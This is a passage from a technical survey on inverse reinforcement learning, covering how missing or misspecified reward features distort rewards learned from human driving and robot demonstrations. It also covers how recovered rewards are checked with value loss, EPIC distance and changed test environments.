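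Bobu and colleagues propose collecting more data, and more varied data. Some reward may explain each input separately, but eventually no single reward will explain them all. This works well against features that match people's choices by chance. With 48 choices instead of 12, the chance that any of the 50 features agrees with cyclists in at least 40 cases is below 1 in 10,000. It does not help against a stand-in that is consistently correlated with the missing feature, such as street width, unless the recordings include places where the correlation fails.

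### Detection since 2020

*Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (Zurek, Bobu and colleagues, 2021) applies the same idea to robots that help a person steer. Such a robot infers the user's intention and assists, which gets in the way if that intention is not in the set it can recognize. The robot in this paper hands back control when no intention in its set explains the user's input, then learns the new intention from how the user finishes the task. In a user study, this method worked better than earlier ones when the intention was new to the robot, and it still performed well when the intention was already in the set.

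Inferring β is still not standard practice. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that most current Bayesian methods require the designer to specify it. Its experiments in simulated grids used demonstrators of four skill levels, from random to optimal, and paired each with learners that assumed each of the four levels. The effect of a wrong assumption depended on both the size of the error and the amount of data. The paper leaves estimating β from demonstrations to future work.

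Another way to measure misfit does not use β at all. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) scores a candidate reward by how far the demonstrator falls short of the best possible policy under it:

shortfall of r = (value of the best policy under r) − (value of the demonstrator's policy under r)

An optimal demonstrator has a shortfall of 0 under the true reward. If a competent demonstrator has a large shortfall under every reward that the features can express, that suggests a missing feature. As with β, the weights must have a fixed length for this comparison, because every demonstrator has a shortfall of 0 under a reward that is zero everywhere.

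The most developed recent method looks for features that people demonstrated badly. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, replace the single β with one for each feature:

P(path) ∝ exp(β₁θ₁φ₁ + β₂θ₂φ₂ + … + β_kθ_kφ_k)

If β₂ is 0, the person paid no attention to feature 2, and the robot cannot learn its weight from the demonstrations. The robot detects this from how much each feature varies across demonstrations. Someone who concentrates on keeping a cup upright holds it at a similar angle every time, while the distance to a laptop they forget about varies between attempts. Merker and colleagues simulated demonstrators who attended to different sets of features to find out how much variation to expect in each case. The robot picks the set of neglected features that best matches the variation it observes, then asks the person to concentrate on those features in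 new demonstrations.

A feature can also vary because the person does not care about it, so a language model first removes features that seem irrelevant to the task. In simulations with a seven-joint arm, the robot did almost as well as one that was told which features the demonstrator had neglected.

This method assumes that the feature list already contains everything relevant, so it does not address omitted features. If a feature were missing, the method's signal could be misleading. A learner with only the delay feature would see the driver's delay vary widely, conclude that he had neglected it, and ask him to demonstrate how he feels about delay.

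The evidence from people is also limited. In a study with 12 participants and a real arm, demonstrations improved the learned reward when the robot named the neglected feature, but not when it gave no guidance. The researchers made sure that the robot always named the right feature, so the study tested whether the explanation helped, not whether the robot could detect the neglected feature. The same is true of the user study in *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), where the robot uses the diagnosis to choose what to ask. In that paper's simulations, if the robot mistakenly flags a feature that the person demonstrated well, it discards what it had learned about that feature and performs worse until the person's answers replace the lost information.

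In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) consider that the recorded data may be incomplete. For example, a doctor may react to how a patient looks, while the hospital's data contain only test results. Their algorithm quantifies how much the decision-maker may have observed that is missing from the data. They tested it on simulated navigation, a simulator of cancer treatment and intensive care records.

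## Reward features in models of human driving

Self-driving cars share the road with people, so engineers have good reason to find out what human drivers want. A car can use the reward recovered from another driver's behavior to predict what that driver will do next. It can also plan its own movements with a reward fitted to human driving, so that other road users can anticipate them more easily. Researchers can read the fitted weights as a description of someone's driving style.

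Using the wrong reward features does little harm to predictions as long as new situations resemble the recorded ones. It is more likely to cause errors in a planner, because a planner searches for the manoeuvre with the highest reward, which may be one that no recorded driver tried.

Huang, Wu and Lv (2020), in *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe two drivers by their reward weights. The first driver's weights put speed above comfort, and the model assigned a probability of nearly 75% to him moving into the right lane to overtake, which he did. The second driver's weights put comfort first, and the model assigned a probability of 88% to him staying in his lane, although the left lane was faster. Both accounts sound reasonable, but they are limited to the model's features, which don't include the driver's destination.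 The recorded stretch of road has an exit on the right. If the first driver had changed lanes to take it, the model could still only have accounted for the move in terms of speed, comfort or risk.

### The usual features

Papers on driving tend to use similar short lists of reward features. The table's formula for lane position comes from *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2018). The other formulas come from Huang and colleagues, who calculate the features ten times a second and add up the values over five seconds of driving.

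| Feature | Formula at one moment |
|---|---|
| Speed | v |
| Acceleration | abs(dv/dt), with a separate feature for sideways acceleration |
| Jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes) | abs(da/dt) |
| Headway | exp(−gap to the car ahead / v) |
| Risk from behind | exp(−gap to the car behind / that car's speed) |
| Lane position | exp(distance to the target lane / lane width) |
| Collision | 1 if the car hits something, otherwise 0 |
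| Interaction | total braking that the car forces on others |

Changing a feature's weight cannot correct the assumptions in its formula. Huang and colleagues use speed itself, while Sun and colleagues penalise (v − speed limit)², which assumes that everyone wants to drive at exactly the limit. As with the earlier driver who wanted to travel at 50 km/h, recordings of slow traffic cannot distinguish the two formulas. Huang and colleagues' data come from such traffic, with cars taking about 50 to 70 seconds to cover 640 metres in the morning rush (33 to 46 km/h).

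Designers also define the headway feature differently. Some use exp(−h), where h is the headway in seconds, and others use exp(−h²). Both equal 0.37 at one second, but at two seconds the first is 0.14 and the second is 0.02. A driver who likes to stay two seconds behind the car in front would look quite different under each.

Jerk is hard to measure because software has to calculate it from recorded positions by taking differences three times. At ten frames a second, a random error of 1 cm in each position puts the calculated jerk off by about 45 m/s³, several times more than hard braking produces. Huang and colleagues smoothed their recordings and then replaced each driver's path with a smooth curve, because the noisy human paths could hardly match the jerk of the smooth paths that the model compared them with. The fitted jerk weight therefore describes the curve, which leaves out any small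 corrections the driver made.

They also fixed the collision weight at −10 and learned only the other weights from the recordings, because this made the predictions more accurate. If no recorded driver crashes, a larger penalty always makes the recordings more probable, so the data cannot determine its size.

### Lane changes with and without courtesy

Drivers also react to the trouble that they cause other people, and the table's first seven features leave this out. Sun and colleagues tested what happens to the fitted weights when a designer adds it. They define courtesy through the other driver's cost, or negative reward:

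courtesy cost = max(0, other driver's cost − that driver's lowest cost in an alternative situation)

The maximum means that a car gets no credit for making the other driver better off than in the alternative. They consider three alternatives, in which the car is absent, does everything it can to help, or carries on as before. The choice changes the car's behavior in one simulation, where a person wants to turn right while the car approaches from the left. If the alternative is that the car carries on as before, the courteous car goes first, because the person would have had to slow down anyway. With either of the other alternatives, it brakes and lets the person go.

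The test on real drivers used 153 recorded left lane changes on Interstate 80 in California. Two rewards, one with courtesy and one without, were fitted to 100 of them, and the other 53 were kept for testing. The weights below apply to costs, so a higher number means a stronger dislike. In both fits, the weight on distance to the target lane is 1.

| Cost feature | Weight without courtesy | Weight with courtesy |
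|---|---|---|
| Distance to the target lane | 1 | 1 |
| Deviation from the speed limit | 20,800 | 196 |
| Jerk | 580 | 67,000 |
| Steering rate | 391 | 236 |
| Closeness to other cars | 4.37 | 6.53 |
| Courtesy | not on the list | 98,900 |

Leaving out courtesy makes the speed weight 106 times larger and the jerk weight 115 times smaller. The ratio of the speed weight to the jerk weight therefore grows by a factor of about 12,000, which does not depend on how the weights are scaled. Read literally, the fit without courtesy describes people who badly want to drive at the speed limit and hardly notice rough acceleration. The fit with courtesy describes people who want a smooth ride, avoid troubling the driver behind, and care much less about the limit.

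One possible explanation is that speeding up before a lane change spares the car behind from braking. Without a courtesy feature, the same acceleration looks like a preference for speed and an indifference to jerk. Sun and colleagues did not test this explanation. Their method also assumes that every recorded lane change is locally optimal, meaning that no small change to the path would lower its cost. If the drivers were being courteous, their lane changes may not be optimal under any weighting of the shorter feature list, and the weights from such a fit are hard to predict.

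The reward with courtesy fitted the training data better, but Sun and colleagues point out that an extra feature can always improve the fit. The 53 test cases are better evidence, because paths planned with courtesy were closer to what the drivers had done and left larger gaps for the car behind. Sun and colleagues describe the improvement as significant, but they only plot the errors and don't give numerical values.

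The test shows that the shorter list of features lacked something, but it is weaker evidence that the missing motive was courtesy. The feature for closeness to other cars uses only distance, so a car approaching fast from behind counts the same as one falling back at the same distance. A driver who fears a rear-end collision would also avoid making the car behind brake hard, so the courtesy feature could be capturing that fear instead.

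### One reward for each driver or one for everyone

Sun and colleagues fitted a single reward to 100 lane changes, as if one person had made them all. When drivers differ, this can produce the same symptoms as a wrong feature list. Suppose that half of the drivers on a road are hurried and accept a short gap 88% of the time, while the other half are patient and accept it 12% of the time. None of them cares which lane they are in, but 90% of the drivers in the left lane are hurried and 90% of those in the right lane are patient. Drivers then accept about 80% of short gaps on the left and 20% on the right, so a shared reward makes short gaps more acceptable in the left lane. When a hurried driver moves to the right lane, the shared reward predicts a 20% acceptance rate, but the driver's actual rate is still 88%. The designer might look for a missing feature of the right lane, although the model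 lacks only a separate set of weights for each kind of driver.

Huang and colleagues compared the two approaches on recordings from US Highway 101. They chose 100 vehicles, half of which changed lanes, and cut each vehicle's drive into 50 five-second pieces. For each piece, the model generated about 30 candidate paths with different target speeds and lanes. They then fitted the reward weights by maximum entropy. They fitted each driver's own reward to 35 pieces of that driver's drive and kept the other 15 for testing. They fitted the shared reward to 150 pieces of driving by 20 vehicles.

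The error in the next table is the distance, after five seconds, between the driver's real position and the closest of the model's three most probable paths.

| Reward | All features | Without the interaction feature |
|---|---|---|
| One for each driver | 2.07 m | 2.20 m |
| One for everyone | 2.68 m | 3.41 m |

Using one shared reward instead of individual rewards raised the error by 0.62 metres, more than four times the increase from removing the interaction feature from the individual rewards. Two simpler methods did worse: standard car-following and lane-changing formulas had an error of 4.50 metres, and assuming constant speed had an error of 4.99 metres. However, these methods produce only one path each, compared with three attempts per case with the fitted rewards.

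The comparison between individual and shared rewards is not quite fair either. Fifty pieces of five seconds each, taken from a drive of about a minute, must overlap, with a new one starting roughly every second. Huang and colleagues assigned the pieces to training and testing at random, so most test pieces share several seconds with pieces used to fit the driver's own reward. The short list of features limits overfitting, but some of the individual rewards' advantage may come from testing on nearly the same moments they were fitted to.

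Removing the interaction feature raised the error by 27% for the shared reward and 6% for individual rewards. This is probably because weights fitted to one minute of one person's driving can adjust to make up for the missing feature during that minute, while shared weights have to suit many drivers in different traffic and have less room to adjust. If so, fitting each driver separately improves the predictions but also makes an omission harder to detect. In either case, the omission would have been hard to detect from the training fit. Without the feature, the log-likelihood per piece fell by only 0.08 nats for individual rewards and 0.06 for the shared one, although the shared reward's test error rose by 73 centimetres.

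The model of the surrounding traffic also affected the result. In the main experiment, other cars could brake when a candidate path cut in front of them. When Huang and colleagues made them follow their recorded paths instead, the training error fell slightly, but the test error of the shared reward rose to 3.17 metres. Many lane changes that are safe in reality end in a simulated crash if the car behind never brakes. The model therefore underestimates how many reasonable options the driver turned down, and this error distorts the fitted weights. The features and their formulas are the same in both versions, so checking the feature list alone would not reveal the cause.

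### Learned weights against hand-tuned ones

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2022) later used a similar list of features for city traffic in *Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving*. Their planner combines seven features with a neural network that predicts how other road users will react to each candidate path. The features are speed relative to the limit; the largest acceleration, jerk and sideways acceleration along the path; headway; sideways distance to other vehicles; and predicted collisions. They fitted the weights on 10,564 cases from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large collection of recorded city driving, and used another 2,246 for testing.

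On this dataset, the planner with its seven weights predicted driving about as well as a neural network that scored the same paths without a hand-written list of features. The best of the planner's three most probable paths ended an average of 2.78 metres from the recorded one, compared with 2.91 for the network, and the planner chose the right lane in 90.1% of cases, compared with 89.9%. Some error remained even when the researchers gave the planner the true future movements of everyone else. They attribute it partly to the coarse set of candidate paths and partly to the linear cost function, which cannot fully represent how a driver judges a situation.

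The team also compared the learned weights with weights that an expert had tuned by hand for the same features. The learned weights gave clearly more human-like choices, although the paper shows this comparison only as a plot. A maximum-margin method, like Abbeel and Ng's, did almost as well as maximum entropy, so the fitting method mattered much less than whether the weights came from data. But the team measured success by closeness to recorded driving, which the learned weights had been fitted to reproduce. The expert may have had a different goal, and weights tuned to drive more safely than the average driver would score worse on this measure.

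It is also unclear whose preferences the weights describe. The researchers fitted them only to the vehicle marked as the self-driving car in each Waymo scene, because those vehicles' tracks contain no aggressive or unsafe behaviour. This excludes bad examples, along with much of what a car needs to know to predict the other drivers around it.

### What happens when a car misreads a driver

If a learner attributes a driver's behaviour to the wrong feature, a car that relies on the recovered reward can mispredict him in new situations. Suppose that a driver moves over when another car joins the motorway. Moving over lowers his reward by 1 because it takes effort, and forcing the other car to brake would lower it by 2 because he is courteous. Under the Boltzmann-rational model, he moves over in 73% of cases. In the recordings, every joining car would also have ended up just in front of him if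 he had stayed in his lane, so a learner with a headway feature and no courtesy feature infers that he dislikes short headways. If a later car would join just behind him and have to brake to fit in, he still moves over in 73% of cases, but the recovered reward predicts 27% because staying in his lane would not shorten his headway.

A self-driving car on the slip road that relied on this prediction would brake unnecessarily, wasting time and possibly surprising the traffic behind it. The opposite mistake is more dangerous. If the driver cares only about his own headway and the learner mistakes this for courtesy, the car predicts that he will make room in 73% of cases, but he does so in 27%.

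This chain of consequences is an argument, and the driving studies above measured only its first steps. Sun and colleagues measured the change in the weights and planned paths, and Huang and colleagues measured the change in prediction error on the same stretch of road. None of the studies put a driver whose motive a model had inferred incorrectly into a new kind of situation and measured how badly the model predicted his actions, or how a car using that prediction behaved.

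Huang and colleagues (2020) directly measured a related problem, in which a fitted reward is given inaccurate feature values. They replaced the recorded movements of other cars with forecasts, as a real car would have to, and left the weights unchanged. Rewards fitted to individual drivers remained more accurate than the shared reward but lost more accuracy. Their error rose from 2.07 to 2.32 metres, while the shared reward's error rose from 2.68 to 2.72 metres. The researchers explain that bad forecasts distort the headway and risk features, which have high weights for most drivers.

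Omitting a feature can have more dramatic effects in planning than in prediction. In one of Sun and colleagues' simulations, an obstacle blocks the car's lane and a person approaches from the other direction, while another vehicle waits behind the car. The courtesy feature covers only the approaching person. When its weight is high enough, the car reverses to block the vehicle behind until the person has passed. Sun and colleagues present this as collaborative behaviour, while noting that it may be impractical on real roads. It could also be seen as the result of leaving out courtesy to the people in the vehicle behind.

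Huang and colleagues designed their 2020 reward only to choose among about 30 sensible candidate paths. They say that using it in ordinary reinforcement learning, where a car could try anything, needs further investigation. They also acknowledge that hand-crafted features cannot fully represent what drivers respond to.

### Checks on hand-written driving rewards

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer chooses the reward's weights as well as its features. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed the rewards in 19 papers that trained simulated cars, and studied ten of them in detail with help from the researchers who wrote them. They propose eight checks for a reward function. Failing any of the first four shows a fault in the reward, and failing any of the others is a warning.

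| Check | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward encourages a way of driving instead of measuring its outcome |
| Preference order | The reward ranks two drives differently from how people would |
| Risk tolerance | The reward accepts more risk than people would |
| Loopholes | Trained cars behave badly in a way that the reward encourages |
| Missing attributes | An outcome that matters is not in the reward |
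| Redundant attributes | Two parts of the reward count the same outcome |
| Trial and error | The designer adjusted the reward until the trained car looked right |
| Incomplete description | The paper omits details such as the discount factor |

Thirteen of the 19 papers rewarded rules of thumb, such as keeping to the middle of the lane, steering straight or avoiding lane changes. Each habit usually goes with good driving, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. In inverse reinforcement learning, the same quantities would be stand-in features. The algorithm would infer a negative weight for a lane-change feature from a careful driver who mostly stays in lane, even if he cares only about arriving safely.

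Knox and colleagues tested how reward functions rank a car that stays parked against one that crashes halfway to its destination. The crash scored higher under seven of the nine rewards for which they could do the calculation. The reward published with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, gives one point for each metre of progress and almost no penalty for damage. On a one-kilometre route, crashing halfway earns about 501 points, compared with 0 for staying parked.

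The other two rewards put the parked car ahead, so Knox and colleagues asked how much risk they tolerate. One of them, from a 2018 paper on crossing junctions, gives +1 for getting across, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every fifth of a second. If a crossing takes four seconds and the time limit is 20 seconds, a successful crossing earns 0.8, a crash halfway earns −10.1 and staying parked earns −1. The reward is indifferent between driving and staying parked when the probability p of success satisfies

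−1 = 0.8p − 10.1(1 − p), so p = 0.835

That is about five successful crossings for every crash. If a crossing is 20 metres long and a crash counts as half a crossing, driving scores better than staying parked when the car covers at least 110 metres per collision. Even under the most cautious of the nine rewards, driving would still score better than staying parked for a car that crashes, by Knox and colleagues' rough estimate, 2,000 times as often as drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17.

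Designers could reply that these cars drove only in simulators, and that a heavy crash penalty can teach an untrained car never to move. Knox and colleagues address the second objection by suggesting that the penalty start small and rise to its proper value as the car improves. The final reward would then reflect the risk that people accept, without preventing the car from learning early in training.

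Missing attributes are harder to find by calculation because they are not in the formula to be tested. A reward that counts progress and ignores the passenger does not penalize hard braking, even if its designer objects to it. A designer who adds the right attribute must still choose how to measure it. If progress means the share of the route completed, a taxi that always drops people off halfway scores the same as one that completes half of its trips and cancels the rest before they start, though Knox and colleagues would prefer the second.

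All eight research teams who described their design process had adjusted their rewards by trial and error. Learning the weights from people would replace that step, but Knox and colleagues point out that IRL traditionally still relies on attributes that someone chose in advance. They also see no apparent way to judge a learned reward without knowing the true one, and suggest their checks as a partial test. This test is limited when the designer fixes the collision weight, as Huang and colleagues did, because whether the reward passes the crash test then depends largely on a weight that was not learned from the drivers.

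### Rewards in 2025 and 2026

Recent systems can replace the hand-written reward formula with a neural network and still keep its features. In *IRL-VLA*, Jiang, Heng and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict how good a proposed path is from camera images and the path itself, then used its predictions to train a driving model that came second in a 2025 competition. They describe the reward network as inverse reinforcement learning, but it learns to reproduce eight sub-scores that a simulator calculates by fixed rules, including ones for collisions, staying on the road, traffic lights, progress and comfort. It adds these up using the weights of the official competition score, not weights inferred from human choices.

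The official score has a ninth part, extended comfort, which Jiang and colleagues left out of their reward because it needs two simulations of every scene. On the first stage of a difficult benchmark, training with the reward network raised the overall score from 74.4 to 74.9, while extended comfort fell from 76.0 to 72.4. Such a fall is expected when the optimised reward omits a feature, but this is only one comparison and the fall could have another cause. If the benchmark had not measured extended comfort either, the designers would have seen only the improvement.

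In their survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026) list generalisation as a main attraction of IRL, because a car can optimise a recovered reward in situations that the recordings do not contain. They also warn that recovered rewards may not transfer between roads of different shapes or between different traffic densities, but they cite no experiment for this limitation.

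Feature misspecification is one reason to take the warning seriously. How much weight a listed feature absorbs from an omitted one depends on how the two vary together, which changes with traffic density. In a queue, going faster usually means getting closer to the car ahead and making someone behind react, whereas on an empty road speed affects neither. A speed weight fitted in the morning rush may therefore include part of the driver's preferences about other cars, and it would still include that part on an empty road at midnight.

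The lane changes that Sun and colleagues studied and the commuters that Huang and colleagues studied come from the same public collection of recordings, but were filmed on different highways. Each group tested its rewards only on the highway used to fit them. A researcher could fit a reward on one highway, with and without the courtesy or interaction feature, and measure how much accuracy each version loses on the other.

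## Checking a recovered reward in simulation

No one can observe a human driver's true reward, so researchers mostly test inverse reinforcement learning on simulated agents. They choose a true reward, simulate an agent that acts on it, run the learner on the agent's behaviour, and compare the recovered reward with the one they chose. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, did this by training a simulated expert on a known reward, which they hid from the learner.

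The simplest test worlds are grids, where a researcher can calculate the best policy exactly. Abbeel and Ng's highway adds traffic, but they described its driving styles in words, so there is no numerical reward to compare with the fitted weights. Levine, Popović and Koltun (2011) scattered coloured objects over a grid to make an "object world". A cell is good if it is close to objects of two particular colours and bad if it is close to only one of them, and the other colours are irrelevant. No weighted sum of distances can express that rule, so the object world tests whether a learner can cope with the wrong functional form.

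CARLA is far more realistic, with cities, weather, traffic and simulated sensors. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) surveyed about 100 papers that used it. The most common measures were success rate, collision rate, deviation from the lane and an overall driving score. These measure how well a car drives, but a car can score well on all of them even if its reward differs from its demonstrator's.

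### The same reward in three towns

Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write value loss as

value loss of π in world T = (value of the best policy in T) − (value of π in T)

with both values calculated under the true reward. The policy π is usually the best one for the recovered reward.

In the cyclist example, the true reward is −1 for slowing down and −3 for passing a cyclist at speed, and there is a cyclist in half of the cases. A car that plans with the true reward slows for every cyclist and keeps its speed otherwise, so it averages −0.5 per choice. A car with the delay-only reward always slows, so it gets −1 per choice, a value loss of 0.5.

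The stand-in reward penalises the car for keeping speed on narrow streets rather than for keeping speed past cyclists. In the training town, where every cyclist rides on a narrow street and every clear road is wide, a car with this reward always does the right thing. Elsewhere it loses 2 at each cyclist on a wide street, because it gets −3 instead of −1 by keeping speed, and it loses 1 on each clear narrow street by slowing unnecessarily.

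The table compares three towns. Half of the streets are narrow in each, and half of the cases have a cyclist.

| Where cyclists ride | Delay-only: best action chosen | Delay-only: value loss | Stand-in: best action chosen | Stand-in: value loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow streets only (training) | 50% | 0.5 | 100% | 0 |
| Both kinds equally | 50% | 0.5 | 50% | 0.75 |
| Wide streets only | 50% | 0.5 | 0% | 1.5 |

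The stand-in reward is perfect in the training town but worse than the delay-only reward in the other two towns. A test that keeps the correlations of the training data cannot distinguish the stand-in reward from the true one, so a useful test has to break those correlations.

### What each measure misses

The share of best actions is easy to calculate, but it counts all mistakes equally. In the town where cyclists ride on both kinds of street, the two rewards lead to the best action equally often, but the stand-in reward leads to a 50% larger loss because some of the resulting mistakes involve speeding past a cyclist.

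Researchers also compare feature expectations, but only for features they have listed. Suppose a simulated driver chooses Boltzmann-rationally under the delay-only reward. He slows in 57.5% of cases, exactly as often as the real driver, so the gap in average delay is zero. But he slows equally often with and without a cyclist, and his average true reward is −1.21 per choice, compared with −0.75 for the real driver.

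Value loss reflects both kinds of error, but only in the worlds that the researcher tries. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis et al., 2020) gives the example of a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, and a learner that infers the ranking A, C, B. The agent goes to A under either ranking, so the test shows no value loss. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the user's least preferred state.

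Value loss can also be high when the recovered reward is correct, because policy training may fail. Tien and colleagues ruled out a training failure for their spinning robot by checking that the robot scored well under the recovered reward.

### Comparing the rewards directly

Gleave and colleagues avoid training a policy altogether. Their measure, the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) distance, compares two reward functions on a sample of transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the state that follows. It first puts each reward into a standard form that removes potential shaping:

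C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

The capital letters S, A and S′ stand for states and actions drawn at random. If shaping raises the reward for arriving in s′ and lowers it for leaving s, the averages in the brackets change by the same amounts in the opposite direction, so the shaping cancels. The distance then depends on the correlation ρ between the two standard forms:

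EPIC distance = √((1 − ρ)/2)

It is 0 for rewards that differ only by shaping and positive scaling, 0.71 for uncorrelated rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

The cyclist example can be calculated by hand. If only the immediate reward counts (γ = 0) and the sample contains both actions equally often, a reward is put in standard form by subtracting the two actions' average reward in each situation. The true reward becomes +1 for slowing and −1 for keeping speed when there is a cyclist, and −0.5 for slowing and +0.5 for keeping speed when there is not. The true reward's distance from the delay-only reward is 0.58 whichever of the three towns the sample comes from. Its distance from the stand-in reward is 0 in the training town, 0.67 in the town where cyclists ride on both kinds of street, and 0.95 in the town where they ride only on wide ones.

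Comparing rewards directly still requires varied situations, but it makes them easier to include, because EPIC can compare the two rewards on transitions that are impossible in the training world. A researcher can add "cyclist on a wide street" to the sample without building a new town or training a car to drive in it.

*STARC* (2023) shows that EPIC amounts to three steps: put both rewards into a standard form, scale each to length 1, and take half the distance between them. It treats these steps as a general recipe for comparing rewards. Half the distance between two vectors of length 1 at an angle θ is sin(θ/2), so the delay-only reward is about 72 degrees from the true one. (Skalse and Abate's distance is on the same kind of scale.)

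Gleave and colleagues also prove that a small EPIC distance limits the value loss, even in a world with different transition probabilities:

value loss ≤ 16K · ‖R‖₂ · (EPIC distance) / (1 − γ)

‖R‖₂ measures the size of the true reward. K measures how well the sample covers what the agents will do. If a transition is at some moment K times as likely under the best policy for either reward as in the sample, the bound must be K times larger. If the sample contains no cyclists on wide streets and the car will meet some, no finite K is large enough and the theorem does not apply.

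The bound can also be very loose. If transitions are sampled uniformly from all conceivable ones on a 10 by 10 grid with five actions, K is only guaranteed to be at most 50,000. With K at 50,000 and a distance of 0.01, the bound on the loss is 8,000 · ‖R‖₂/(1 − γ), which is more than any policy could lose. Leaving out impossible moves reduces K, and Gleave and colleagues recommend sampling broadly from plausible transitions.

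A recovered reward can be far from the true reward and still be harmless. In an environment where actions have no effect on what happens next, all policies are worth the same, so even optimizing the opposite reward loses nothing. Gleave and colleagues point out that no distance between rewards can guarantee a minimum loss in every environment.

### Moving the walls after learning

Several groups have tested recovered rewards in environments that differ from the training environment. Fu and colleagues developed adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's actions from a policy's, and trains the policy to fool the classifier. The classifier contains a reward function and a separate shaping term, so the shaping does not have to become part of the reward.

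"Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning" first tests reward recovery on small random worlds with 16 states and four actions, where the true reward is 1 for acting in one particular state and 0 otherwise. A recovered reward that could depend only on the state matched the true one up to a constant, and it still led to optimal behaviour after the transition probabilities were changed. A recovered reward that could also depend on the action encoded which actions had been good in the training world, so a policy optimised for it in the new world did only slightly better than acting at random.

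In a larger test, a simulated agent had to reach a target in a maze. The way round the wall was on the left during training and on the right during testing. Most of the recovered rewards encouraged the agent to take its old path, which was now blocked. The agent reached the target consistently only with a state-only reward recovered by AIRL.

Fu and colleagues also trained a four-legged "ant" to run, then shrank and disabled its two front legs. An ant trained in this altered body on AIRL's state-only reward turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs, scoring 130.3. An ant trained on the true reward scored 315.5. A policy copied directly from the healthy ant scored −58.8 and did not move forwards. In the altered body, training on the recovered reward therefore worked much better than copying the policy, but much worse than training on the true reward.

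The state-only restriction is an assumption about the feature list. A reward that depends only on where a car is cannot penalize the actions that got it there, such as sharp steering. The restriction can lower performance even when the agent stays in the training world. On a simulated cheetah, AIRL scored 891.9 with a state-only reward and 1,839.8 without the restriction, though the difference was much smaller on three other tasks. Luo, Cao and Yu (2022), in *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, called the assumption strict. They instead learned a description of states and actions that contains as little information as possible about the training world's dynamics, and tested it on four simulated bodies.

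Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, ask what a learner should do when it has no such assumption to rely on. They take the average over a bounded set of the rewards that explain the demonstrations. For an expert who always takes an optimal action, this average has a simple form in the states the expert visited:

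r(s, a) = 1 if the expert takes action a in state s, and 0 if the expert takes another action there

One illustration uses a 10-by-10 grid where the expert moves right for a few steps and then stops. In the test world, every arrow action moves the agent in the opposite direction. An agent that maximises the average reward mostly tries to repeat the expert's actions, so it presses "right" where the expert did and moves left.

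Whether that is sensible depends on what the expert wanted. If he was walking towards something on the right, repeating his actions takes the agent away from it. Lazzati and Metelli compared their agent with one that copies the expert's pattern of states and actions as closely as possible. They did not report the value loss under a known true reward, so the simulation illustrates how the method generalises but does not show that it recovers the expert's goal.

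### Choosing worlds that tell rewards apart

A changed world can also help during learning. Kleine Buening and colleagues let the learner choose where the expert gives the next demonstration. The learner holds a belief about the reward and looks for the world T in which even the best policy for that belief would have a high expected loss:

choose T to maximise min over π of E_R[value loss of π in T under R]

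Suppose a learner thinks the driver is equally likely to care about cyclists or about narrow streets, with the weights from the cyclist example. In the training town, the same actions are best under both rewards, so the expected loss is 0. The expected loss per choice is 0.25 in a town where cyclists ride on both kinds of street, and 0.5 in a town where they ride only on wide streets. The learner therefore asks for a demonstration in the last town, which best separates the two explanations.

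In one simulation, a learner chose where to place obstacles in a maze with three goals worth 1 each and lava worth −1. It could not move the goals or the lava, and it saw two expert demonstrations in each maze it chose. After three mazes, it had located all three goals and all the strips of lava. A learner that watched the expert in one fixed maze found only the nearest goal, because the expert had no reason to visit the others. Random mazes also did not reveal all the goals, and some were impossible to solve.

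The researchers then used a continuous maze and three simulated bodies with altered gravity or body parts. For each task, they created 20 worlds for demonstrations and 10 different ones for testing. Every method received 50 demonstrations. In every test world, they trained a new policy on each recovered reward, then scored the policy with the true reward. In the table, 100 is the expert's performance and 0 is a random policy's.

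| Method | Maze | Hopper | Half-cheetah | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIRL, original world only | 52 | 34 | 16 | 44 |
| AIRL, several worlds chosen at random | 53 | 56 | 40 | 53 |
| AIRL, several worlds chosen by the learner | 71 | 52 | 35 | 69 |
| Copying the expert's actions, original world only | 22 | −6 | −14 | 130 |

AIRL did much worse here than its original tests might suggest, and more demonstrations from the same maze did not help significantly. Demonstrations in several worlds improved the results on every task, at least slightly. Letting the learner choose the worlds worked better than choosing them at random for the maze and the swimmer, but random choice did about as well for the other two simulated bodies.

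In the swimmer test, copying actions worked better than using any recovered reward, and even beat the expert's benchmark, because the original movements still worked after the environment changed. Changing the environment therefore does not always make a test harder. To test whether a learner has learned the goal, researchers need changes that make the old behaviour a bad way to reach it.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also lets the learner choose the world, but the learner picks the one expected to provide the most new information about the reward weights. The paper measures success by the largest value loss across the test worlds. In one experiment, each learner could choose among 10 random worlds with 20 states and five actions. After 100 demonstrations, the researchers tested the results in 1,000 new worlds. The table gives the largest loss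 in hundredths, averaged over 20 runs.

| Source of demonstrations | Training worlds all very different | Some training worlds similar, others not |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen for information | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Chosen by Kleine Buening and colleagues' method | 3.32 | 16.52 |
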